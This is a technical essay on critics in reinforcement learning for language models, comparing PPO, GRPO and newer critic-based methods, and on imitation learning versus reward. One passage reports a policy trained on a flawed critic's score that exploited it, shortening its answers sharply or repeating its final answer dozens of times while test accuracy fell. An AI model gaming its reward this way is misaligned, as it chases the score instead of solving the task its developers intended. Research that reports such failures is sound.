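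So Yuan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 for the critic, which then learned directly from the final mark, and kept a lower $\lambda$ for the policy. With pretraining and separate values of $\lambda$, the model solved 41.9% of AIME problems, compared with 35.8% for GRPO in the same setting. With pretraining alone, it solved 29.4%.

This doesn't clearly show that reward decay was a serious problem. The 29.4% matches the score they report with $\lambda$ set to 1 for both networks. If both figures come from the same run, the comparison shows the policy did better with a lower $\lambda$, but it doesn't test whether the critic needed a higher one.

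Setting the policy's $\lambda$ below 1 raised the score by about 12 points, to 41.3% at 0.95 and 41.9% at 0.99. DeepSeek had got its best PPO results at 1, as had Kazemnejad and colleagues. The results probably differ because bootstrapping does harm only when the critic is inaccurate, and Yuan and colleagues had trained theirs in advance. Yuan and Yue later continued this work with a method called VAPO.

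Neither problem explains why the critic in *VinePPO* couldn't identify the good steps. It learned from final grades with $\lambda = 1$, and a program assigned those grades, so there was no reward model to copy.

### Values that jump while the estimates stay level

In September 2026, Li and colleagues described this remaining fault in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* and named it value flattening. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with PPO, also with $\lambda$ at 1, after briefly training the critic on its own. They then estimated the true value at 19 points in each of 64 answers, using 128 to 256 continuations per point. The true values often changed sharply from one point to the next, while the critic's estimates hardly moved and sometimes moved in the wrong direction.

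The effect of a flat critic on training depends on $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is 1, a flat critic gives every token in an answer roughly the same baseline, which GRPO gets from the group's average score without a second network. This may be why developers lost so little by dropping the critic. When $\lambda$ is 0.95, a flat critic is much worse than no critic. Its TD errors are close to zero until the last token, where the error is the full difference between the reward and the critic's estimate. A token 100 places before the end gets only 0.6% of that error. A flat critic could therefore explain why PPO did poorly at the default setting in DeepSeek's test.

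Li and colleagues give two reasons for the flattening. The first comes from the critic's loss. Every token in an answer has the same target, the final mark $R$. Call the average of the critic's predictions $\bar{v}$, and write each error as

$$v_t - R = (\bar{v} - R) + (v_t - \bar{v})$$

Now square both sides and average over the answer. The cross term is $2(\bar{v} - R)$ times the average of $v_t - \bar{v}$, which is zero by the definition of an average. That leaves

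$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar{v} - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar{v})^2$$

The last term is the variance of the predictions within the answer. Suppose an answer is correct, so $R = 1$, and the critic predicted 0.2 at one point and 0.8 at another. The loss is (0.64 + 0.04)/2 = 0.34. The average prediction is 0.5, so the first term is 0.25 and the variance is 0.09, for the same total of 0.34. A critic that predicted 0.5 at both points would have a loss of 0.25, even if 0.2 and 0.8 were the true chances of success. Li and colleagues call the variance term an implicit penalty on predictions that vary.

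### Does the loss really favour flat predictions?

The algebra is right, but it describes one answer at a time. Over many answers, the same loss rewards accurate predictions. If the true chance of success at some point is $p$ and the critic predicts $v$, the average loss there is

$$p(1-v)^2 + (1-p)v^2 = (v-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The critic's expected loss at any point in an answer is lowest when its prediction $v$ equals the chance of success $p$ at that point, whatever it predicts elsewhere in the answer. Suppose a solver starts with a 0.5 chance of success. Half the time it finds a useful step and its chance rises to 0.8, and half the time it makes a mistake and its chance falls to 0.2.

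| Critic's predictions | Average loss at the start | Average loss after the step | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 at both points | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The true values | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.205 |

The true values have the lower loss even though they vary. Their variance adds 0.0225, but they usually move towards the eventual result, which reduces the first term in the decomposition from 0.25 to 0.1825. Training on final marks would therefore produce the true values, given unlimited data and a large enough network. The flattening must come from limited data or the way training proceeds.

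The critic has much less data to learn from than its number of targets suggests. Li and colleagues used batches of 64 problems, with eight attempts at each. If an attempt averaged 4,000 tokens, the critic would have about two million targets, but they would come from only 512 final marks. A long half-written answer almost never occurs twice, so the critic gets a single mark for it. A network that memorised the attempts could reach zero loss by predicting 1 at every token of each success and 0 at every token of each failure. Yuan and colleagues may have seen a sign of this, as their policy later did worse with 150 steps of pretraining than with 100, which they attributed to overfitting.

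A maze experiment also points to a lack of data. Li and colleagues trained critics on FrozenLake, a game in which an agent crosses a slippery grid to a goal without falling into holes. When they enlarged the grid but kept the training settings the same, the critic's estimates became smoother and less accurate, because the same amount of experience had to cover more squares.

Li and colleagues' second reason is that the critic learns differences within an answer too slowly. Neighbouring tokens share almost all of the preceding text, so the critic represents them in nearly the same way, and correcting its estimate at one token moves the estimates for its neighbours in the same direction. From thousands of such corrections, all based on one mark, the critic quickly learns an overall level for the answer. By the time it learns how the value differs from token to token, the policy has changed.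 During their PPO run, the critic became better at telling successful answers from failed ones, while its estimates varied less within each answer.

### Three positions instead of thousands

As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose Sparse Proximal Policy Optimization (SP³O), which trains the critic only at the points 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through each answer. Answers of at least 6,144 tokens get a fourth point at 95%. The critic still estimates a value for every token, and the policy's training doesn't otherwise change.

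The new critic was better at tracking changes within an answer. Its squared error, after removing each answer's average, was 36% lower at 30% of the way through, 11% lower at 60% and 21% lower at 90%. It was trained at these positions, so the figures don't show how much it improved elsewhere. The models trained with it also solved more problems. The table gives their average accuracy on seven sets of mathematics problems.

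| Model | Before training | PPO | SP³O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 17.95% | 37.60% | 45.57% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 23.58% | 48.50% | 50.51% |

On six other sets of reasoning tasks, the average rose from 51.95% to 59.28% for the smaller model, but only from 64.38% to 66.37% for the larger one. Li and colleagues tested only these two sizes.

The variations they tried leave it unclear why the method works. Training at up to eight positions worked about as well, but most of the benefit disappeared at 16 or 64, which fits their account. But training at three random positions gave 36.59%, slightly worse than ordinary PPO. Random positions are usually far apart, so corrections from close neighbours can't be the problem. If the program draws new positions for each answer, the critic's loss is on average the same as when it trains on every token. The benefit seems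 to come from using particular positions, which neither of their reasons explains.

The extra position at 95%, near the end of the answer, matters a good deal. Without it, the smaller model's accuracy was 44.10%, and its rate of repetitive output was 18.33% instead of 1.12%. Part of the improvement may therefore come from preventing long, repetitive answers rather than from better credit for individual steps.

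### Which of these faults can developers fix?

The poor starting point is the easiest to fix, since 100 steps of pretraining were enough to stop the collapse. Reward decay is also easy to avoid by setting $\lambda$ to 1 for the critic, but then the critic no longer learns by bootstrapping. Losing bootstrapping is acceptable in mathematics, where an attempt soon ends and a program can grade it, but not in Sutton's example of a startup that takes ten years.

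Flattening is harder to remove, because no choice of positions gives the critic more final marks to learn from. But it doesn't seem to be an inherent limit on value functions for text. Despite DeepSeek's doubts about partial answers, *VinePPO* used restarts to estimate the chance of success well from them, and training improved when it used those estimates. So partial answers contain the information needed to estimate the chance of success, at least for short mathematical solutions.

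Restarts provide several results from the same point, where a critic normally gets one. A program can return to any point in a text by feeding the model the same words again. It can't do this in a task that changes the outside world, such as negotiating with a customer. There a critic would have to generalise from other situations, which the critics in these experiments did badly.

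## Does training with a critic beat training without one?

Repairing a critic is worthwhile only if the model learns more than it would if the same computation were used for extra attempts. Since 2025, several groups have compared repaired critics with GRPO and similar methods, and most report that the critic helps. But most tested only one batch size, and few counted the critic's own computation.

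### A repaired critic on AIME

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model at ByteDance with a heavily modified version of PPO, which uses a critic. The model scored 60.4% on the 2024 AIME. Earlier runs from the same base model without a critic had reached 47% with GRPO and 50% with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO. Ordinary PPO scored 5%.

VAPO makes seven changes to PPO. Yue and colleagues removed each one in turn and trained the model again.

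| Change removed | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Training the critic before the policy | 11 |
| Separate values of λ for critic and policy | 33 |
| A λ that depends on the answer's length | 45 |
| A looser upper limit in PPO's clipping | 46 |
| Equal weight for every token in the batch | 53 |
| Extra imitation of the model's own correct answers | 54 |
| Several attempts at each problem | 55 |
| None | 60 |

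The first three changes concern the critic. When any one of them was removed, the model scored below DAPO, so training with a partly repaired critic worked less well than training without one.

VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO isn't all due to the critic, though. DAPO already had the looser clipping and equal token weights, but it didn't train the model to imitate its own correct answers. Without that imitation, VAPO's lead shrinks to 4 points, or about one problem on a 30-problem contest.

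The length-dependent λ deals with the mismatch between PPO's default setting and long answers. For an answer of $L$ tokens, VAPO uses

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{kL}$$

with $k = 0.05$. In a 4,000-token answer λ is then 0.995, and a TD error 200 tokens ahead counts for 37% of its full size instead of almost nothing. The final mark still has almost no direct effect on the first few hundred tokens, so VAPO relies on the critic to carry the signal back to them.

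### Critics that reason before they score

An ordinary critic reads a partial answer and immediately outputs a number. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, argue that this may be too little computation. A network with a fixed number of layers can perform only a fixed number of steps in sequence, and theorists have constructed tasks whose value functions almost certainly need more. Judging half-written mathematics may not be such a task, so Shan and colleagues also trained ordinary critics with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed policy. They did ten training runs at each size, and the large critics were hardly more accurate than the small ones.

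The alternative, GenAC, uses a language model as the critic. It writes out its reasoning about the partial answer and then gives a score from 0 to 10. The prompt includes the size of the model being judged and that model's recent average mark. If the critic predicts $v$ and the attempt ends with a mark of $r$, its reward is $1 - (r - v)^2$. These critics were more accurate than ordinary ones at every size, and the larger ones were better. GenAC's critic picked the best of eight possible next steps 33% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary critic and 12.5% for random guessing.

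Shan and colleagues also tried GPT-5 as a critic, without training it for the task. Its mean squared error was 0.129, compared with 0.051 for their trained 8-billion-parameter critic. GPT-5 was much better at mathematics, but it had not learned how often this policy recovers from its mistakes.

The better estimates improved the policy only slightly. GenAC's policy averaged 51.9% on six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 50.0% for three GRPO runs and 50.9% for three runs with an ordinary pretrained critic. GenAC had only one run, and most of its lead over GRPO came from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which together have 70 problems. It also used about 4.5 times as much computation as GRPO, and Shan and colleagues didn't test GRPO with that much.

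They set λ to 1, so even this critic served only as a baseline. Bootstrapping from such an accurate critic might help more, but they didn't test it.

### Critics that see the answer

Developers can discard the critic after training, so it can use information that the policy will never have. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) gave some critics the correct answer and gave others the rest of the group's attempts at the same problem, along with the marks for those attempts.

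The policy can't copy the answer, because it never sees it. Nor does the extra information change what the policy learns on average, provided that the critic supplies only a baseline $b$. Averaged over the tokens the policy might choose, the baseline's contribution to the update is

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, b\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) = b\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

This works as long as $b$ doesn't depend on which token the policy picks. So $b$ can use an answer key, but not the rest of the current attempt or its final mark.

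Venkatraman and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on reasoning puzzles, on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, and on Sudoku grids that the model fills in one cell at a time. The critics with extra information produced the highest training reward in every setting. The gain was largest on Sudoku, where an ordinary critic would nearly have to solve the puzzle to predict whether a half-filled grid could still be completed. The ordinary critic did worse than GRPO's group average on Sudoku and slightly worse on the program task.

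A second method, called TETHER, hedges against a bad critic by mixing the two baselines:

$$b = (1 - \rho)\, \bar{R} + \rho\, V$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the average mark of the other attempts at the problem and $V$ is the critic's estimate. Training starts with $\rho = 0$. After each batch, the program works out which mixture would have predicted the marks best and moves $\rho$ towards it. TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks, which now included formal proofs. It beat GRPO on two of them, tied on one, and still lost on Sudoku.

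Venkatraman and colleagues gave the methods equal numbers of attempts but not equal computation, and they compared rewards during training, not scores on separate tests. They also found that lowering λ from 1 to 0.99989 clearly improved results on the puzzles. At the maximum length of 8,192 tokens, a λ of 0.99989 leaves the final mark with 40% of its weight at the first token, while 0.95 would leave it with essentially none. DeepSeek had compared only 1 and 0.95, so it did not test the range in which a little bootstrapping may help.

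### One attempt at each task

GRPO can't learn from a single attempt, because it needs the scores of other attempts for comparison. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* that an agent in a complicated or changing environment often gets only one attempt. Their method therefore samples one attempt per task and uses a critic to judge whether it went better or worse than expected. Training also no longer has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group.

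Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, report that training with a critic on one attempt per problem can match or beat group methods that use the same total number of attempts. Their critic learns from final marks, and they restrict its estimates to the range of possible rewards. They tested models of 1.5 billion and 30 billion parameters on mathematics and on answers graded against a list of criteria. The comparison doesn't count the critic's computation and memory. *CAPO* (2026) also reports consistent improvements from a critic in agents that take many turns to finish a task.

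When an agent can't repeat a conversation with a customer to compare the results, a critic can provide a comparison instead, but only if it generalises well from other customers. The experiments on mathematics don't test whether a critic can generalise this well, because their training problems are much more alike than customers are.

### How the batch size decides

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, offer an explanation for the mixed results. Across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, they varied the batch size (the number of attempts that go into each update) and how heavily PPO bootstraps.

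Each batch gives an estimate of the best direction to adjust the policy's weights. A larger batch reduces the noise in that estimate, but not the bias that comes from bootstrapping from an inaccurate critic.

Wei and colleagues measure the accuracy of an estimate by the cosine of the angle between it and the true direction. The cosine is 1 when the two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. For a batch of $B$ attempts, its expected value is roughly

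$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu / B}}$$

The alignment $c$ is the cosine for the average estimate, in which all the noise has cancelled out. The noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of the estimate from one attempt, divided by the squared length of the average estimate. As the batch grows, the cosine rises towards $c$ but never exceeds it.

Suppose that GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 1,000. PPO with heavy bootstrapping has an alignment of 0.9 and a noise scale of 200, and PPO with light bootstrapping has 0.99 and 500. The formula then gives these cosines:

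| Attempts per update | GRPO | PPO, heavy bootstrapping | PPO, light bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Heavy bootstrapping is best for small batches, light bootstrapping for larger ones, and GRPO for the largest, so a test at only one batch size could favor any of the three. In this example, GRPO overtakes heavily bootstrapped PPO at a batch size of about 3,200 attempts and lightly bootstrapped PPO at about 24,000.

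Wei and colleagues checked the formula on two simulated control tasks. In Pendulum, a program learns to balance a pole, and in HalfCheetah, it learns to make a jointed figure run. These tasks take so little compute that the researchers could estimate the true direction from about two million attempts. The formula closely predicted the measured cosines. In HalfCheetah, PPO's alignment was lower than GRPO's at every checkpoint after the start of training, and its noise scale was lower in 66 of 90 comparisons.

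When the only reward comes at the end, longer tasks make training updates noisier. Each attempt's contribution to the update is its final reward multiplied by a sum with one random term per action, and the variance of that sum grows with the number of actions. Lengthening HalfCheetah from 5 actions to 200 raised GRPO's noise scale from 144 to 4,032. In Pendulum, GRPO needed a batch size of 4 to overtake heavily bootstrapped PPO when the task lasted 5 actions, 256 when it lasted 25, and 65,536 when it lasted 200.

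### Mathematics and terminal tasks

Wei and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics and a 4-billion-parameter model on terminal tasks. In a terminal task the model types commands into a computer for up to 64 turns, and hidden tests grade the state in which it leaves the machine. PPO used VAPO's formula for λ with $k$ at 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. At the first token of a long attempt, the final mark then keeps about 0.005%, 14% or 51% of its weight. These are the average test scores, as percentages:

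| Task | Attempts per update | GRPO | PPO, k = 0.1 | PPO, k = 0.5 | PPO, k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | not tested | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | not tested | 37.5 | 38.8 |
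| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | not tested | 39.1 | 38.5 |

The results follow the pattern the formula predicts. PPO scored higher than GRPO at small batch sizes, by as much as 5.9 points in the terminal tasks, but GRPO caught up as the batches grew. In mathematics, heavy bootstrapping became a disadvantage at a batch size of 1,024 attempts. VAPO bootstraps more heavily than any version in the table and used 512 attempts per update, so its advantage over DAPO might have disappeared with a much larger batch.

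The critic's extra computation is worthwhile mainly when each update uses few attempts. In the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 attempts per update did about as well as GRPO with 512, and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours, compared with 342 for GRPO. (A GPU-hour is an hour of work by one AI chip.) Pretraining the critic that all the PPO runs shared took about 50 more GPU-hours, which brings PPO's total to about 141, still less than half of GRPO's. At 2,048 attempts per update, however, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computation.

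The terminal comparison has some weaknesses. Wei and colleagues trained each version only once, so luck may explain part of the gap. They gave every run 200 updates, although GRPO with small batches could have made more for the same money. They also let the critics see the hidden tests and the target state of the machine. In mathematics, a critic that couldn't see the solution trained the policy almost as well, with a difference of at most 0.9 points. There is no such check for the terminal tasks, where it may be much harder to tell whether a half-finished job will pass.

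These results suggest that critics will be more useful if tasks keep getting longer. GRPO needed 256 attempts per update to match lightly bootstrapped PPO in mathematics and 2,048 in the terminal tasks, where each attempt also takes far more compute. But the two kinds of task differ in much more than length, and neither model had more than 4 billion parameters. A larger model might have a more accurate critic, or it might succeed often enough that GRPO needs fewer attempts.

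### A critic in place of the verifier

In all these experiments, something other than the critic decided whether an attempt had succeeded. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) let the critic decide. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with PPO and a verifier, and froze the critic after 800 updates. They then continued training a policy from the same run, using the critic's final estimate as its only reward.

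They first tested the critic by cutting off attempts after a certain number of tokens and comparing its estimates with the eventual results. The table gives the AUC (0.5 is no better than guessing), first across all problems and then only between attempts at the same problem.

| Tokens the critic has read | AUC across all problems | AUC within the same problem |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.958 | 0.53 |
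| 1,024 | 0.967 | 0.60 |
| 2,048 | 0.967 | 0.65 |
| 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.84 |

After 256 tokens, the critic's excellent overall results come almost entirely from recognising hard problems. It barely distinguishes good attempts from bad ones at the same problem. By 4,096 tokens it distinguishes them fairly well, even when they haven't yet reached an answer. This is better than most of the value probes did, although the same-problem figures come from at most 46 problems.

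A critic's mistakes do more harm when its estimate is used as the reward than when it is used as a baseline. With λ at 1, an inaccurate baseline only adds noise. When the estimate is the reward, answers that the critic overrates get more reward, so training pushes the policy toward them.

This critic overrated short answers. Long answers are wrong more often, but the critic gave longer answers lower scores even among attempts at the same problem with the same result. In an early run, Li and colleagues used the critic's raw estimates as the reward, and the policy stopped reasoning. Its answers became 73% shorter within 100 updates, and its accuracy in separate tests fell by 17 points, while the critic's average estimate rose to 0.70 above the true success rate. This run used earlier versions of the policy and critic, but the later policy also shortened its answers, by 35% in 87 updates.

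Correcting the scores for length didn't prevent a later drop in accuracy. Li and colleagues measured how the scores changed with length among correct and incorrect answers separately, then subtracted the average effect of length from the scores. With the corrected score as the reward, one policy reached 29.2% on the 2026 AIME, above the 25.0% peak of ordinary PPO with a verifier. It then fell to 16.2%, worse than before this stage of training. Its responses had grown by a third, and near the end of the run it stated its answer an average of 68 times per response.

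The solution was to give each attempt a reward of 1 if its corrected score is above a threshold and 0 otherwise, so the policy gains nothing by raising a score that already passes. On the 512 attempts used to set the threshold, this rule agreed with the verifier 93.4% of the time. Three runs with this reward stayed stable for more than 300 updates.

After 300 updates, a policy trained this way averaged 41.1% on four tests, compared with 41.8% for one trained with the verifier. Both started at 40.0%. Training with the verifier added only 1.8 points, so a difference between the two methods would have been hard to detect. The threshold also became less reliable as the policy changed. By update 300, the critic's acceptance rate was about 5 percentage points higher than the verifier's would have been.

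The critic still needed a verifier, since it had learned from 563,200 graded attempts. Preparing it took 901 GPU-hours, though this also produced the policy that Li and colleagues started from. Each later run of 300 updates took 281 GPU-hours, 107 fewer than PPO with a verifier and a critic still in training. If we attribute all 901 GPU-hours to the critic, it would take nine such runs to save more than the preparation used.

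*Unlocking the Critic* also suggests that some of the instability blamed on critics comes from making several updates from each batch of attempts, as PPO usually does. Of the 29 runs in which Li and colleagues made several updates per batch, 23 became unstable, compared with 8 of the 45 that made only one. The runs also differed in other ways, including their rewards, but all seven that used a verifier and a single update per batch were stable.

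### Does a critic save computation or add abilities?

Sutskever told Patel that a value function speeds up learning but doesn't make anything new possible. The language-model results from Wei and colleagues fit the second part, because GRPO caught up on both kinds of task when it had enough attempts. They complicate the first part, because at large batch sizes the critic's overhead was greater than its savings.

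VAPO and GenAC both scored higher than their critic-free rivals, but neither group tested whether the rivals might have matched those scores with larger batches. The longest version of HalfCheetah is a better candidate for a task where a critic adds new ability. On that task, PPO with light bootstrapping was still ahead of GRPO at 65,536 attempts per update, the largest batch that Wei and colleagues tried. Even this result is compatible with Sutskever's view, since GRPO might catch up at a million attempts per update.

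Sutskever also hoped that a value function would let a model learn from an attempt long before it ended. The nearest test of this is another experiment in *Unlocking the Critic*, which stopped every training attempt at 4,096 tokens. About half were unfinished, and the critic scored them anyway. After 264 GPU-hours of training, the policy averaged 47.6% in tests that allowed full-length answers. PPO with a verifier averaged 46.6% under the same training limit and took 327 GPU-hours. With a limit of 5,120 tokens, it averaged 48.3% and took 388 GPU-hours. So the critic made it possible to learn from unfinished attempts, at least in this comparison, which had one run of each kind.

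With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the method failed. Fewer than 1% of attempts finished, and accuracy on full-length answers fell from 49.1% to 39.1%. The critic's preference for short answers may have contributed, because that run used its raw score. But the critic was of little use at that length anyway. At 1,024 tokens, roughly the point where the model in Sutskever's example finds its approach unpromising, the critic could recognise a hard problem but was only slightly better than chance at telling good attempts at the same problem from bad ones (AUC 0.60).

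## Does reward teach what imitation cannot?

If a model could learn everything it needs from good examples, it wouldn't need reward or a value function (a critic) to predict it. One of the older arguments that examples aren't enough comes from research on robots and driving.

### How a copier's mistakes add up

Suppose a program learns to drive by copying recordings of a careful driver. The driver never left the middle of the lane, so every recording shows the road from there. When the program steers slightly wrong and drifts towards the verge, its view of the road no longer matches any of the recordings. This makes another mistake more likely, which would take it even further from the situations in the recordings.

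In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell showed that if a copier chooses the wrong action on a fraction $\epsilon$ of the steps in situations the expert visits, it can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over a task of $T$ steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that in some tasks the number of mistakes does grow with the square of the task's length.

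For an error rate of one in a thousand, the table compares a copier that always gets back on track with one that gets every step wrong after its first mistake.

| Steps in the task | Expected mistakes, always recovers | Expected mistakes, never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

Between 10 and 100 steps, the second copier's mistakes increase about ninetyfold.

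Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner first trains on the expert's recordings. Then it drives badly, while the expert labels each situation it gets into, including ending up on the verge, with the action the expert would have taken there. The program adds these labeled situations to the old examples, trains again on everything, and repeats. If one wrong action adds a penalty of at most $u$ when the expert takes over afterward, the total extra penalty over $T$ steps is about $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in situations the learner itself visits. With $u = 3$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, that comes to 3 over 1,000 steps.

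This depends on mistakes being recoverable. If one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, $u$ is as large as the length of the whole task. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm avoids quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can consult the expert while it learns.

DAgger uses no reward, because the expert tells the learner what to do but not how well it is doing. So a learner doesn't strictly need reward to practice recovering from its own mistakes, though people often count this practice as a benefit of reinforcement learning. But it does need an expert to continue every partly wrong proof that a model writes. Using a verifier takes much less work, because it can mark the final answer no matter how the model reached it.

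### When copying is enough

The quadratic bound takes the error rate per step as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, look instead at the chance that the copy departs from the expert anywhere in an attempt. If that happens in 1% of attempts, the copy can lose at most 1% of the maximum reward, however badly those attempts go. Cross-entropy loss adds up to the negative log-probability of the whole text, so minimising it controls this chance directly. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

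$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The left side is how far the copy's expected reward falls short of the expert's. $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The length of the task doesn't appear in the bound. With a million possible policies, 10,000 demonstrations, a maximum reward of 1 and $\delta = 0.05$, the shortfall is at most 0.014 for a task of any length.

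For the length not to matter, the total reward has to stay bounded, as it does when a verifier gives one mark at the end, and the learner has to use the same weights at every step, as language models do. The learner must also be able to represent the expert exactly, which is doubtful. Human writers also don't always do the same thing in the same situation, and for such experts the shortfall shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

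Foster and colleagues tested whether the shortfall grows with length. It didn't grow noticeably with a simulated walking figure or an Atari game, but it did when a small language model had to close a string of open brackets in the right order. They attribute this growth to the expert needing a more complex network to handle longer strings.

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, examined what happens when the learner can't represent its source. They measured the distance between the texts a model produces and the texts it learned from. In their example, next-token prediction picks a model whose squared distance is larger than the best available model's by a factor that grows in proportion to the length of the text. Changing the loss has a limited benefit, because in the worst case a factor of this kind remains for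 any method that adds up a separate loss for each token, including methods that use the losses from DAgger-style training.

No network of limited size can represent everyone who has written on the internet, so compounding error remains a real possibility for language models. A single score for a whole attempt isn't a sum of separate losses per token, so this barrier doesn't apply to it, though that doesn't prove that training on such scores avoids the problem. But imitation doesn't necessarily break down on long tasks. Foster and colleagues' result also weakens the theoretical case for the endogenous reward, which relied on the quadratic bound for imitation.

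### Better than the players it copied

All these guarantees compare an imitator with whoever it copied, but an imitator can sometimes outperform its source. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on text records of online chess games, using only players below a certain rating and without giving the models the rules. The model trained on players rated up to 1,000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1,300 both played at about 1,500.

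They did so only at a low sampling temperature, which makes a model choose its most probable move nearly every time. Suppose that in some position, weak players find the best move 40% of the time and spread the other 60% evenly over six different blunders. A model that copies them perfectly and samples from its probabilities also finds the best move 40% of the time. If it always picks the most probable move instead, it finds the best move every time, because the players choose each blunder only 10% of the time.

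The vote works only if the voters make different mistakes. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 didn't surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues found that the moves in its training games varied less. If nine players in ten make the same mistake, the vote makes things worse, just as training on the endogenous reward would entrench the popular error. Zhang and colleagues say their result shows that a model can remove errors, but isn't evidence that it can find solutions no human expert could devise.

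An imitator can outperform its teachers without any reward, but only by being more consistent than they are. Graded practice also makes a model more consistent, but a verifier rewards the right answer even when it is uncommon, provided the model sometimes gives it.

### When the rules change

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of training directly. SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to reproduce example answers. The experiments used an 11-billion-parameter Llama model and two tasks: a card game in which the model had to combine the numbers on four cards to make 24, and a navigation task in which it had to follow directions through city streets.

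The researchers then changed the rules. In training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, but in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. For navigation, the model learned to answer with compass directions such as "north" and in the test had to answer with "left" or "right". Each prompt included the new rules. Both methods started from the same model, which had already had some SFT, and used the same amount of computation. The scores are percentages under the changed rules.

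| Task | Before | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, shown as an image | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The drop from 80.8% to 1.3% is too large to be explained by worse navigation alone. More likely, the model had learned to answer "north" whatever the prompt asked for. This serious failure came from training on one narrow rule, and examples that covered several rules might have taught the model to follow the instructions. Pretraining text is far more varied than these examples, so the experiment provides little evidence about imitation on that scale.

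The improvement from reinforcement learning also depended on letting the model revise its wrong answers after a verifier replied to them. With ten rounds of this, the score in the changed card game rose by 5.99 percentage points, but with one round it rose by only 0.48. Some of the benefit may therefore come from learning to use the replies, or just from having more tries.

Reinforcement learning also couldn't replace imitation here. When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial SFT, every run failed because the model rambled and the verifier couldn't extract an answer to reward. When they started from a model with too much SFT, reinforcement learning couldn't undo the damage. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero successfully without worked examples, but started from a far larger and more capable network.

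Training a policy with a reward model learned from human preferences usually works better in practice than training it on those preferences directly. It isn't obvious why, since the reward comes from the same data that the model could imitate. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) note in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that going through a reward model can lose information but can't add any. They prove that both methods produce the same policy under ideal conditions, including perfect optimisation and equally expressive policies and reward models.

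Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations on a summarising task and favour the one that recognising a good answer is simpler than producing one. A Sudoku solution, for example, is easier to check than to find. The reward model can learn to recognise good answers from limited data, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that satisfy the reward model. A verifier with an answer key also provides new information each time it marks a new attempt, an advantage their argument doesn't cover.

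### New abilities or more reliable ones?

At Tsinghua University, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether graded practice teaches a model to solve anything it couldn't solve before. They used a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is right. To estimate it, researchers sample $m$ attempts, count the $c$ that are right, and compute

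$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{m-c}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn from the $m$ are all wrong. With 2 right answers in 16 attempts, pass@1 is 12.5% and pass@4 is 45%.

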